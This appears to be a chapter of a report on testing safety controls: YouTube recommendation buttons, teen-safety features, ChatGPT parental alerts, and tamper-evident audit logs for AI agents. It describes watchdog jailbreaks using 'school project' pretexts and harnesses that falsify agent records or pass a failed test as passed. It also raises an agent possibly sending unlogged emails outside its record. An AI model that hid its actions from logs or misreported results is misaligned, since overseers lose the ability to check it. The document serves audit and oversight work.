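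### Mozilla's trial of YouTube's buttons

YouTube's software recommends videos, and viewers can try to override it by clicking "Dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or by removing a video from their watch history. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether this changes what viewers see.

For Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the four signals. In the control group, it sent nothing. The sixth group saw no extra button, so that Mozilla could measure whether an easier button leads people to give more feedback.

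The control group shows what would have happened without the control being tested, a comparison the broker lacked when it tested deferral. Recommendations change anyway as people's interests shift. If Mozilla had looked only at volunteers who sent a signal, it might have attributed that change to the button.

For scoring, Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards. A pair counted as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar under a written policy. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and software trained on their judgements estimated the rest of about 163 million. The share of bad recommendations that a signal prevented is

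1 − (bad recommendation rate with the signal / rate in the control group).

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that, by this measure, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

These figures come from the pairs that people judged, and Mozilla deliberately included many that its software had flagged as risky. Tubefilter (2022) gives the control group's rate as 39%, but across all pairs it was only about 2.3%. Tubefilter also calls the 39% a share of participants, although Mozilla calculated its rates over pairs of videos. The comparison rests on fewer people than the 22,722 volunteers in the headline, because only 6,147 of them rejected a video.

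According to 9to5Google, YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. Mezha reports that a spokeswoman added that "Not interested" removes a single video and the channel button is meant to block a channel.

This reply largely succeeds against the headline figures. *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want* (Lodewick, 2022) quotes a help page that promised only "several ways to influence" recommendations, and Mozilla's own data show some influence. Mozilla also conceded that one click perhaps should not suppress a whole topic.

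The reply does not excuse the channel button's failures, because the button's label is a definite promise to block the channel. In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the rejected channel, compared with about 0.1% when the button told YouTube to block it. The block removed roughly three quarters of these recommendations. Some of the rest may have appeared because volunteers went back to the channel themselves, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case. The remaining recommendations are a real fault, though a smaller one than "prevents 43%" suggests.

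*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested the same controls with fake accounts in August 2022. Each of 139 accounts watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then used one method 40 times to get rid of the topic.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in homepage recommendations on the topic (Liu and colleagues) |
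|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which videos the account disliked |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's study and the most effective in the study that used fake accounts. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, on any subject, and kept watching whatever they liked. The fake accounts clicked the button up to 40 times on a single topic and did nothing else. Both results can be right, but a viewer who clicks once or twice should expect a result closer to Mozilla's.

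The 88% also applies only to the homepage. Beside a video that was already playing, none of the methods had a statistically significant effect, though with five accounts per topic and method, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. A tester who checked only the homepage would have passed a button that did little or nothing elsewhere. In a survey of American adults, Liu and colleagues found that 44% did not know the button existed.

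### Forty-seven safety tools on Instagram

Auditors of child safety features use test accounts because it would be irresponsible to recruit thousands of children to find out whether strangers can reach them.

In September 2024 Instagram's owner, Meta, introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default and limit who can message a teenager. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering leader turned whistleblower, and the university research group Cybersecurity for Democracy checked 47 of the 53 safety measures on Meta's list. They created teenage accounts with the default settings and tested them immediately and again after two weeks. They used other accounts to pose as parents or as adults looking for teenagers. They recorded their screens so that others could check the findings.

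Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, published the results with two other campaign organisations. The scoring rule had three grades:

| Rating | Rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The tool is gone, or a user can get round it by accident or in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | It works, but it only reduces harm, does nothing for the wider community, or is off by default | 9 (19%) |
| Green | It works, prevents harm, benefits the wider community and is on by default | 8 (17%) |

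The three-minute limit is a good idea because it shows how much effort was enough to defeat the control. This matters since a control that takes an expert three weeks to defeat may still protect most teenagers.

Fairplay describes the green tools as the ones that worked as advertised, but a tool that does exactly what Meta promised gets only a yellow rating if teenagers have to switch it on. The share that worked as described is therefore closer to 36%, which counts the yellow and green tools together.

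One weak filter may also have produced several of the red ratings behind the 64%, because Meta's list consists of announcements, and several can concern the same protection. Béjar told Hendrix (2025), in *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, that eight or nine of them dealt with aggressive messages. He first tested these with one extremely abusive comment, and none of the protections reacted. The audit also used only iPhones, so it did not cover Instagram on other phones or in a browser.

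Meta responded by accusing the auditors of misstating how its tools work, according to the Irish Examiner article *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*. The company said that teenagers with the new accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

Meta's claim could be true even if most of the tools are faulty, because a few effective ones, such as private accounts by default, might account for the whole improvement. The auditors had said plainly that they did not measure how often teenagers come to harm, so the claim did not address what they had tested. Meta also did not rebut the individual findings, since it named no tool that the auditors had misjudged. After the first round of tests, it did fix one serious fault that let adult accounts message teenagers who did not follow them.

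### Eighty-six features on four platforms

Laura Edelson of Northeastern University, who had worked on the Instagram audit, then led a larger audit of Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*, it ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that also supported the earlier audit.

The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* describes a simpler scoring rule, under which a feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically use it. The breakdown below follows Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*.

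| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| Passed | 35 |
| Missing: the testers could not trigger it | 9 |
| Broken | 22 |
| Broken and buried in the settings | 12 |
| Buried, but not broken | 8 |

In total, 51 of the 86 features failed. Buried features have their own category, so readers who care only whether a feature works can add those eight to the 35 successes, which makes 43, or half.

Duffy's reprinted CNN article, *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*, gives failure rates of 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok. (Northeastern's chart has slightly different counts for Instagram and YouTube, but they add up to only 50 failures.) Snapchat had 11 features to test, so one more pass or failure would move its rate by nine points.

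The companies disputed the results on different grounds, and some of their objections are better than others.

Snap, which owns Snapchat, said that the researchers had deliberately bypassed its protections and did not behave like typical users. This is a fair objection to some tests, but not to tests of a barrier against adult strangers, because the barrier is meant to stop adults who deliberately try to get past it. The test was also simple. In 2023 Snap had said that teenagers would not appear in another user's search results unless the two had several friends in common. The researchers typed a teenage account's username into the search box and could then send it a friend request. The New York Times got the same result nearly a month after the researchers had told Snap about the problem.

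Meta had a stronger case on one feature. The testers had posted a bullying comment from one teenage account to another and seen no prompt to reconsider, so they marked the prompt as missing. Meta told Duffy that the prompt does not appear when the two users follow each other. If the test accounts followed each other, the test does not show whether the prompt works. The testers could settle this by repeating the test with accounts that do not follow each other.

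Meta was also right about the wording of its rule on private messages. It had promised to stop adults from starting conversations with teenagers who don't follow them, and in the tests it did. The researchers objected that an adult can reply without restriction or warning once a teenager has written first. That is a reasonable criticism of the design, but it does not show that the feature is broken.

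YouTube and Meta said that time limits set by parents, unlike the reminders in the audit, cannot be dismissed. The audit left out parental controls, so its findings apply only to what children see or can switch on themselves. YouTube also said that 84% of parents who had used its tools for supervised accounts reported that the tools gave them confidence, but parents can be confident in tools that don't work.

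TikTok answered that an internal review had found its features working as intended. An unpublished review is weak evidence against a test that others can repeat, and TikTok had partly fixed one fault the researchers found, in which its search function suggested harmful terms to a teenage account. When a New York Times reporter checked in late June, after TikTok had learned of the problem, those suggestions were gone. But after a few searches about dieting, the reporter's suggested content still filled with posts that glorified not eating.

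A pass needs to be interpreted as carefully as a failure. The audit counted TikTok's version for children under 13 as a success because it removes search and messaging. In *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2025) had found that 83% of the videos on that version's main page were not directed at children, and that some were inappropriate. The two results are compatible because the audit assessed what children can do in the app, while the earlier study examined what they see there.

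### Crisis alerts from a chatbot

OpenAI offers parents a control that resembles the lender's deferral to a loan officer. OpenAI says that if ChatGPT's systems detect that a teenager may be at risk of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, they contact the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI adds that no system is perfect. Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* points out that parents first have to link their account to the teenager's, so the control does nothing for families that haven't.

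Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, tested the alerts end to end with a linked teenage account. She repeatedly sent messages that, by OpenAI's own description, should have set off an alert, and received none. Her article appeared on the website of BrightCanary, which sells software for monitoring children's phones. Because the company profits if parents distrust OpenAI's alerts, the test is worth repeating, though the conflict of interest doesn't justify dismissing it.

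The result cannot show where the alert process failed. The software may have missed the messages, a reviewer may have read them and seen no acute distress, or the alert may have been sent but not reached the parent. A failure on one account also doesn't show how often alerts fail in general. Ten independent attempts without an alert would suggest, at 95% confidence, that alerts work less than about 26% of the time. But ten messages from one account are not independent, since a reviewer might judge them all together.

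A better test would use several pairs of linked accounts, each with one conversation that psychologists had written and rated beforehand. Some conversations should be sad but not alarming, to measure false alarms. OpenAI could also send a harmless trial alert to each parent account to rule out a delivery fault.

Other tests have examined the chatbot's answers instead of its alerts. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and, according to Newser's *Watchdog Slams 'Ineffective' ChatGPT Guardrails for Teens*, classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* reports that some harmful answers came only after the researchers said the request was for a school project or a friend. A tester should count those answers separately from answers to plain requests.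 Neither count would show whether OpenAI alerts parents, since the alert can work or fail regardless of how the chatbot answers.

A red team would also vary the chatbot's settings. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* notes that teenagers can make the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic, while OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid it from encouraging emotional dependence. The team would run the same conversations at the default and warmest settings to check whether the rule holds in both.

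### Trials, test accounts and expert probing

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with real users | The average effect of a control, compared with having none | Whether the control withstands a determined adversary |
| Test accounts | Whether a control works under set conditions, and which condition makes it fail | How often real users meet those conditions |
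| Expert probing | That a particular failure exists | How common it is, and how many others remain |

The right method depends on the claim. "Adults cannot message teenagers who do not follow them" allows no exceptions, so a single message that gets through disproves it, and a sample as large as Mozilla's 22,722 volunteers is unnecessary. "This button improves your recommendations" is a claim about averages, so an expert who finds one bad recommendation has little evidence against it. Testing it requires comparing people who used the button with people who did not.

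More realistic tests are harder to control. Liu and colleagues accept that Mozilla's field trial provides better evidence about ordinary use than fake accounts can. They chose fake accounts because Mozilla's volunteers might have watched more videos like those they had just rejected, or also clicked YouTube's own buttons, which would make the comparison less clear.

The methods also work well in sequence. Béjar first tried the tools himself and quickly found problems with most of them. He then brought in Edelson's group, which turned his tests into fixed scenarios that others could repeat. A trial makes sense once testers know which control is worth the expense.

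The broker could adapt Mozilla's design to test the insurer's review button. With its clients' consent, it randomly picks 100 of 200 refused claims, requests reviews of those immediately, and waits two weeks before requesting reviews of the rest. Suppose that within those two weeks the insurer reverses 18 of the 100 refusals it was asked to review and six of the other 100. If the button did nothing, a gap this large would arise only about 2% of the time. The broker would then have good evidence that the button has an effect, but not that a person reviews the claims.

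### Permission, bystanders and disclosure

Many online services forbid fake accounts and automated access in their terms, so even a careful audit may break a contract. The company can then close the accounts or sue. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson and other NYU researchers who were studying political advertising through a browser extension that volunteers had installed.

Breaking a website's terms is not necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that researchers would not violate the main US computer crime law merely by creating fake accounts that a website's terms prohibit. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling, and a website's owner could still sue for breach of contract. Other countries have their own laws. In *Does This Button Work?*, Mozilla asks policymakers to give public-interest researchers clear legal protection.

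The broker can avoid most of this uncertainty by getting written permission. The agreement should specify the systems, accounts and dates it covers, list the actions that are off limits, and include a phone number for halting the test. It should also let the broker publish the results, because an insurer that can veto publication will be tempted to release only the favorable ones. As with the covert test claims, the agreement need not specify exactly when each test will happen.

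A company's permission does not cover everyone a test may affect. The Instagram testers sent messages from their adult accounts to their own teenage accounts, so no real child received them. They left two of Meta's announcements untested because testing them would have required uploading harmful content. Avoiding such uploads means losing some evidence. Meta argued that the later audit may have found no warning screens because no sensitive posts appeared in the test feeds, and the surest way to rule that out would be to put such posts there. A company could solve this problem by providing a closed copy of the app with harmless posts that its filter treats as sensitive.

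In Mozilla's trial, the control group's button did nothing, so some volunteers kept receiving videos similar to the upsetting ones they had rejected. They had agreed to take part in an experiment about video recommendations, but giving a teenager in crisis an alert button that does nothing, for comparison, would be indefensible. Even invented emergencies can do harm if they take reviewers' time away from real ones, so testers should agree with the provider on how many to send and when.

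When a test exposes a fault that others could exploit, the tester should tell the provider first, with enough detail to reproduce it, and set a date for publication. Edelson's team warned Instagram and Snapchat about the most serious problems before releasing its results. The published version should describe the fault without explaining how to exploit it.

Advance notice also lets the provider fix only the examples in the report. TikTok's search suggestions disappeared, but similar material kept appearing in the suggested content. A retest therefore needs to cover new examples and other parts of the app as well as the original case. The tester should publish both results with their dates and the software version.

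## Checking audit logs against independent records

A tester sees only the cases the tester starts. The broker can press a stop button 59 times and submit hundreds of claims, but it depends on the provider's log for everything else the system did that month. To serve as evidence, the log needs both log integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them, and log completeness, meaning that it contains every event it should. A provider that advertises a "tamper-proof audit trail" is promising integrity at most.

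### What a useful entry contains

Suppose the broker's rented agent emails a client to ask for a missing invoice. A log entry reading "email sent, 10:02" would prove little in a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists eight things that an entry should record. The examples in the table are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Email client 4471, with one attachment |
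| Policy check | Rule on external email, version 3: needs approval |
| Human approval | J. Brandt, 10:02:11, with the text shown to her |
| Executed action | The exact command, with recipient and attachment |
| Effect | Mail server accepted the message at 10:02:15 |
| Sources | The client file the agent had read; live system, not a test copy |
| Software | Versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation | A scheduling agent assigned the task, for this client only |

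The log entry records what the model proposed separately from what the software did, because a fault or an attacker can change the recipient in between. Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a log of made-up actions, a text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. Searching the correct field returned only the relevant entry.

Zhao notes that a current draft internet standard on the identity of AI agents requires logs to include the requested action, but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet this requirement by showing that an agent sent an email, without showing who received it.

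The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* adds the system's state at the time, including its version, instructions and key settings. For the lender, that would include the confidence threshold in force on the day. The article also proposes a test that takes little effort, in which a regulator picks one recent case and gives the company, say, 72 hours to produce the complete file. A company that fails has a gap to fix before the next request, but it has not necessarily done anything wrong.

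### How a later edit shows

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code for the entry before it:

code(*n*) = H(entry *n*, code(*n* − 1)),

where H is the hash function. If somebody changes entry 40 from "refused" to "approved", its code changes and no longer matches the one stored with entry 41. Deleting an entry or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

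However, whoever controls the log can repair the break by recalculating all the later codes. A digital signature does not prevent this if the provider holds the signing key, because the provider can sign the new version too. Such a rewrite can be detected if somebody else keeps a copy of the latest code, called a checkpoint. For example, the insurer could email the broker the latest code every evening. The code reveals nothing about the claims, but if the insurer later rewrites an entry from before that evening, the chain will no longer contain the code the broker received.

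Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with an invented log of 10,000 actions at ten positions and checked which protections exposed the change.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain with sealed batches | Chain, batches and outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a different, consistent log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

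The chain alone missed changes to the last entry because no entry follows it. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 caught those changes. But a dishonest provider would probably rewrite the log so that all its codes fit together, and only the outside checkpoint detected such a rewrite.

Batches also help with confidentiality. The software combines the codes of 100 entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one code remains (a Merkle tree). To prove that an entry belongs to the batch, the provider has to disclose only seven other codes and none of the other 99 entries. The insurer could show the broker the entries about the broker's clients, and prove that they come from the log behind the checkpoint, without revealing anyone else's claims.

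A checkpoint protects only the log entries made before it. If the log is checkpointed once a day, in the evening, the insurer can rewrite that day's entries until then. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 actions with a checkpoint every 100 actions. They accept that a timestamping service may be simpler for parties who already agree on one.

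They also state that their system does not guarantee completeness. If an event never reaches the logging software, the chain, signatures and checkpoints all still pass because no record has been altered.

### Three logs of the same emails

Zhao's invented firm promises that "a person approves every external email". The first section turned that promise into a testable claim about the agent's emails with attachments in March 2026, each of which needed an approved permission for its recipient and attachment. To find what any one log might lack, the auditor compares the agent's log with those of the authorisation server, which issues the permissions, and the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through. The gateway also calculates a hash of each attachment, so the auditor can tell whether the agent sent the approved document.

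The auditor first looks at the agent's settings, which include an approval step but don't limit the addresses it may write to. The settings show only what the agent could do, so the auditor turns to the logs to find out what it did in March.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Permission g-5531 | A user approved g-5531 at 10:02:11 | Delivery at 10:02:15; recipient and attachment match | Meets the policy |
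| tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat window, but no permission | Complete, with no matching permission | Delivery to an outside address; attachment matches | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | No permission, and no identifier to link it to the other logs | Lost for that hour | Cannot show an approval | Undecidable |
| Fourth email in a later comparison | No entry | No matching permission | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

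Email tx-23 is enough to refute the claim, because the server's log is complete for the whole period when someone could have approved a permission.

The firm can't argue that a person approved tx-23 by confirming it in the chat window, because the definition of approval both sides agreed on excludes such confirmations. The agent's own interface also wrote the confirmation, so the entry shows only that somebody or something confirmed the email under the user's account.

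For tx-31, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage. No surviving record shows that anyone permitted the email, but someone may have, so the auditor cannot tell whether it broke the policy.

The fourth email shows how an intact log can be incomplete. The signature and hash chain on the agent's log both pass verification, but the log lists three emails, while the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that bypassed its log, or the log may have dropped the entry. Somebody may also have rewritten the whole chain, since nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint. But a person may equally have sent the email from the same account, so it does not refute a claim about the agent. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email would show whether the agent sent this one. If the gateway also refused to deliver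 emails without a permission, it would have stopped tx-23.

### When the agent's own software is the only witness

Many real agents have no counterpart to the firm's gateway. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 frameworks for building and running agents. In all 16, the only writer of the record was the harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. Three frameworks kept a log that accepts only additions, but the harness wrote that too. (A language model read the source code to reach these verdicts, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16, giving the last framework partial credit. The study's human annotators did not recheck this point.)

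To test whether a hash chain would help, the researchers added one to the coding agent Aider and made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because the harness had calculated it from the false entries.

Records can also lose entries without any such interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this fault and a similar one, 19 of 28 records from runs with GPT-5.5 lacked calls that the model had made, though nothing in those 19 records looked wrong.

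To test whether a careful reader could notice alterations, the researchers had five coding agents work on 14 programming tasks, twice each. They copied 115 of the resulting records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. Three language models and 20 volunteers then judged originals and copies separately. The last column below gives *d*′, the measure of sensitivity from the section on human reviewers, calculated from the two rates.

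| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 1.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 0.82 |
| Volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 0.95 |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine records. Even Claude would not help an auditor much if tampering were rare. If ten of 1,000 records were false, Claude would flag about five of them, along with about 50 genuine ones.

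The models could tell which software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, so they did not fail because the records were too hard to follow. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who has a language model summarise a log may therefore get an accurate summary of a false record, along with too much confidence in that record.

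A second record made far more difference than a better reader. The researchers ran the agents in a closed environment that kept its own ledger of the messages between harness and model, the programs started and the files changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Items found only in the ledger were omissions, and items found only in the record were additions or changes. In one test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before they produced the records. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. (It flagged 15 of those, but for calls that SWE-agent really had dropped.)

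Good rules take some work to write, however. On an earlier set of records in five formats, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals when it used only the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and only one remained after the researchers added more exceptions.

Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would satisfy them. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the ledger succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. After a one-line fix that allowed each ledger item to match only one entry, all 50 of the model's further attempts failed.

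In the hardest case, the harness reported to the model that a failed software test had passed. The ledger of messages then contained the same false result as the record. The ledger of programs exposed the false report in all 11 runs where this happened, because it contained the failure code that the test program had returned.

These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers ran the closed environment themselves. A dishonest provider could falsify its ledger as well as its log, so the researchers compared their ledger with copies held by the model's developer. All 708 model calls matched. An outsider who doubts the provider needs a similar copy held by someone other than the provider.

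### A test with 200 marked actions

The broker can create such a record itself. With the software company's permission, it has the rented agent carry out 200 actions over two weeks. Each action is marked with the unique name of an invented client. Each also leaves a trace on a server or in a mailbox that the broker controls. The actions should include every type the company says it logs, such as emails, file updates, scheduled jobs and the work of helper agents. The names should look ordinary, because the company could otherwise recognize the test entries and take special care with them.

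The broker then requests the log for the two weeks and matches it against its own record in both directions:

- From its own record to the log: a marked action without an entry is an omission.
- From the log to its own record: an entry without a trace may be invented, but the action may also have failed, or the broker's server may have missed it.

Suppose 194 of the 200 actions appear in the log. The log is then an estimated 97% complete for such actions, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 94% to 99%. If the company had promised to log every action, the six omissions would show that it broke the promise, provided the broker has ruled out late entries and clock differences. Finding all 200 would not prove that the company kept the promise, because up to 1.5% of such actions could still be missing, at 95% confidence.

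The total can also hide a pattern in the omissions. If helper agents performed 20 of the 200 actions and all six omissions are among them, the log lacks 30% of the helpers' actions and may be otherwise complete. The broker should also compare the contents of entries, since an entry with the right time but the wrong recipient would be worse than a missing entry.

Requesting the log gives the company a chance to add missing entries before it replies. Evening checkpoints prevent this, because inserting an entry afterwards would change every later code. The broker therefore needs to start collecting checkpoints before the test.

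The figure of 97% says nothing about actions that the broker did not start. An employee of the software company might open a client's file directly, or the agent might send an email that nobody asked for. The broker's server and mailboxes can reveal some of these actions, much as the gateway revealed the fourth email. If an action leaves no trace in any record outside the company's control, this test cannot find it. (The next section gives the general proof.)

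### Gaps in Microsoft's logs

Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found a serious gap in July 2025 by doing something very similar. He was trying to produce entries in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, to test a product. As he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened it. Users could also cause this deliberately by wording a request in a certain way.

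Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault as missing content in the log events, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. The log therefore recorded an interaction with Copilot but left out the file, so counting entries alone would not have revealed the fault.

Microsoft told Korman that it would complete the fix by 17 August 2025. It classed the fault as "important" but, according to Korman, did not plan to tell its customers. He adds that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Pistachio sells security products and benefits from the attention, but the other two accounts support its description of the gap. Companies that relied on the log before the fix may still have incomplete records of who read which file.

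The audit log for Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, also had gaps. Microsoft documents which administrative actions the log covers. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs noticed that changes to some agent settings produced no entry, then found that the log lacked some of the documented actions. A provider's own list of logged events is therefore a good source of marked actions.

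### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Even a complete record is useless to outsiders if the company that holds it does not hand it over. On 25 April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car's computer sent Tesla a "snapshot" of the crash data. Angulo and the Benavides family sued and asked for the data, but Tesla maintained that it had never received a snapshot.

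The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's control units. In October 2024 the plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole snapshot from those units, along with evidence that the car had transmitted it to Tesla. Tesla then admitted that it had the data all along. It said it had searched its servers using the identifiers for the car's computer and the trip, and had found nothing.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) called this a "negligent failure" and made Tesla pay the costs of recovering and testing the data. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately hidden the snapshot or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs' lawyers still think it was intentional. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a member of the Autopilot team testified that someone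 at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the central database.

Tesla's own software had written the copy in the car, so the copy was not a strictly independent record and could not have shown whether the car had recorded the crash correctly. But the police held it, and that was enough to show that Tesla had received data it said it did not have.

A video made from the snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The plaintiffs' lawyer used the data to argue that the car should have warned the driver that the road was ending, while Tesla used it to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the $243 million verdict in February 2026.

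The plaintiffs were lucky that the second copy survived, because the car had automatically marked it for deletion moments after Tesla confirmed receipt. The hacker who found it told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not recover the data from such a crash today. Outsiders who may need a second copy should therefore agree in advance who will keep it and for how long.

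### Where the logging standards stand

Two standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves out. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is intended to support the Act directly. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft's topics include how to choose which events to log and what a system must record for monitoring after sale and by the business that uses it.

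Neither standard was final in September 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. According to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970 had been at the final ballot stage since 28 August, and prEN 18229-1 was "Under Approval" on 29 September. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If that date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months to apply the standard before they must comply with Article 12.

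VDE's list of topics does not include a record kept by another party. Zhao proposes that standards require one. For every kind of consequential action, each deployment would name a second system, such as a mail gateway, to keep its own log, and would regularly compare the two logs. The second log should contain only the fields needed for the comparison, because it would otherwise become another store of personal data to protect.

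## Claims that outside tests cannot settle

Even thousands of marked actions would not help the broker detect an action that left no trace outside the software company, because the broker would have the same evidence whether or not the action took place.

### One log, two possible histories

Suppose the software company claims that a person approved every transfer of a client's file to another business in March. The agent's log lists two transfers, each with a valid approval. The claim is true if those were the only transfers, but false if the agent also made a third that nobody approved and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only the log cannot tell which happened, because the entries are the same in both cases.

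Zhao proves this observation. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all its records. A rule takes some of the records and returns one of the three verdicts from the first section: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

If the rule reads the same records in two worlds, it must return the same verdict in both, because it has no other input. If the claim is true in one world and false in the other, "supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" in both.

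The proof applies to any auditor, however skilled, and to any software. It also covers tests if the tester's questions and the system's answers count as records. A tester can choose each question based on earlier answers, but two systems that have given the same answers so far will get the same next question.

Two results follow for the controls in this report:

- **Missing coverage.** Suppose the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. Then no sound rule can ever return "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong anyway. If it is true, there is another world with the same records plus one unrecorded violation, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". This holds even for a log with signatures and outside checkpoints.
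- **Unrecorded approval.** Suppose a person must approve each transfer and its recipient, but for one transfer no independent record shows this. Then there is a possible world in which nobody approved it and the company's software wrote the same log entry. The same problem arises if an independent record shows that J. Brandt approved "a transfer" but omits the recipient.

Refuting a claim takes less evidence than confirming it. The log is complete and contains no approval for email tx-23, so the records are enough to prove the claim about the firm's emails false.

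### Where the assumptions may fail

Zhao assumes that the company may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. Zhao also assumes that independent parties accurately record whatever passes through their systems, that the company cannot alter those records, and that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's owner.

Each assumption can fail. Dai and colleagues had an agent's software insert sentences the model had never produced. Coworkers share passwords. Zhao also counts a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm as independent, but the same management oversees both teams and could order them to change their logs.

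Dropping an assumption cannot make the company's claim easier to support. It only adds possible worlds, and a rule that is sound in all of them must also be sound in the original ones, where it could not return "supported". But dropping an assumption can invalidate a verdict of "contradicted". If faulty software logs a transfer that never happened, the lack of an approval for it does not show that the claim is false.

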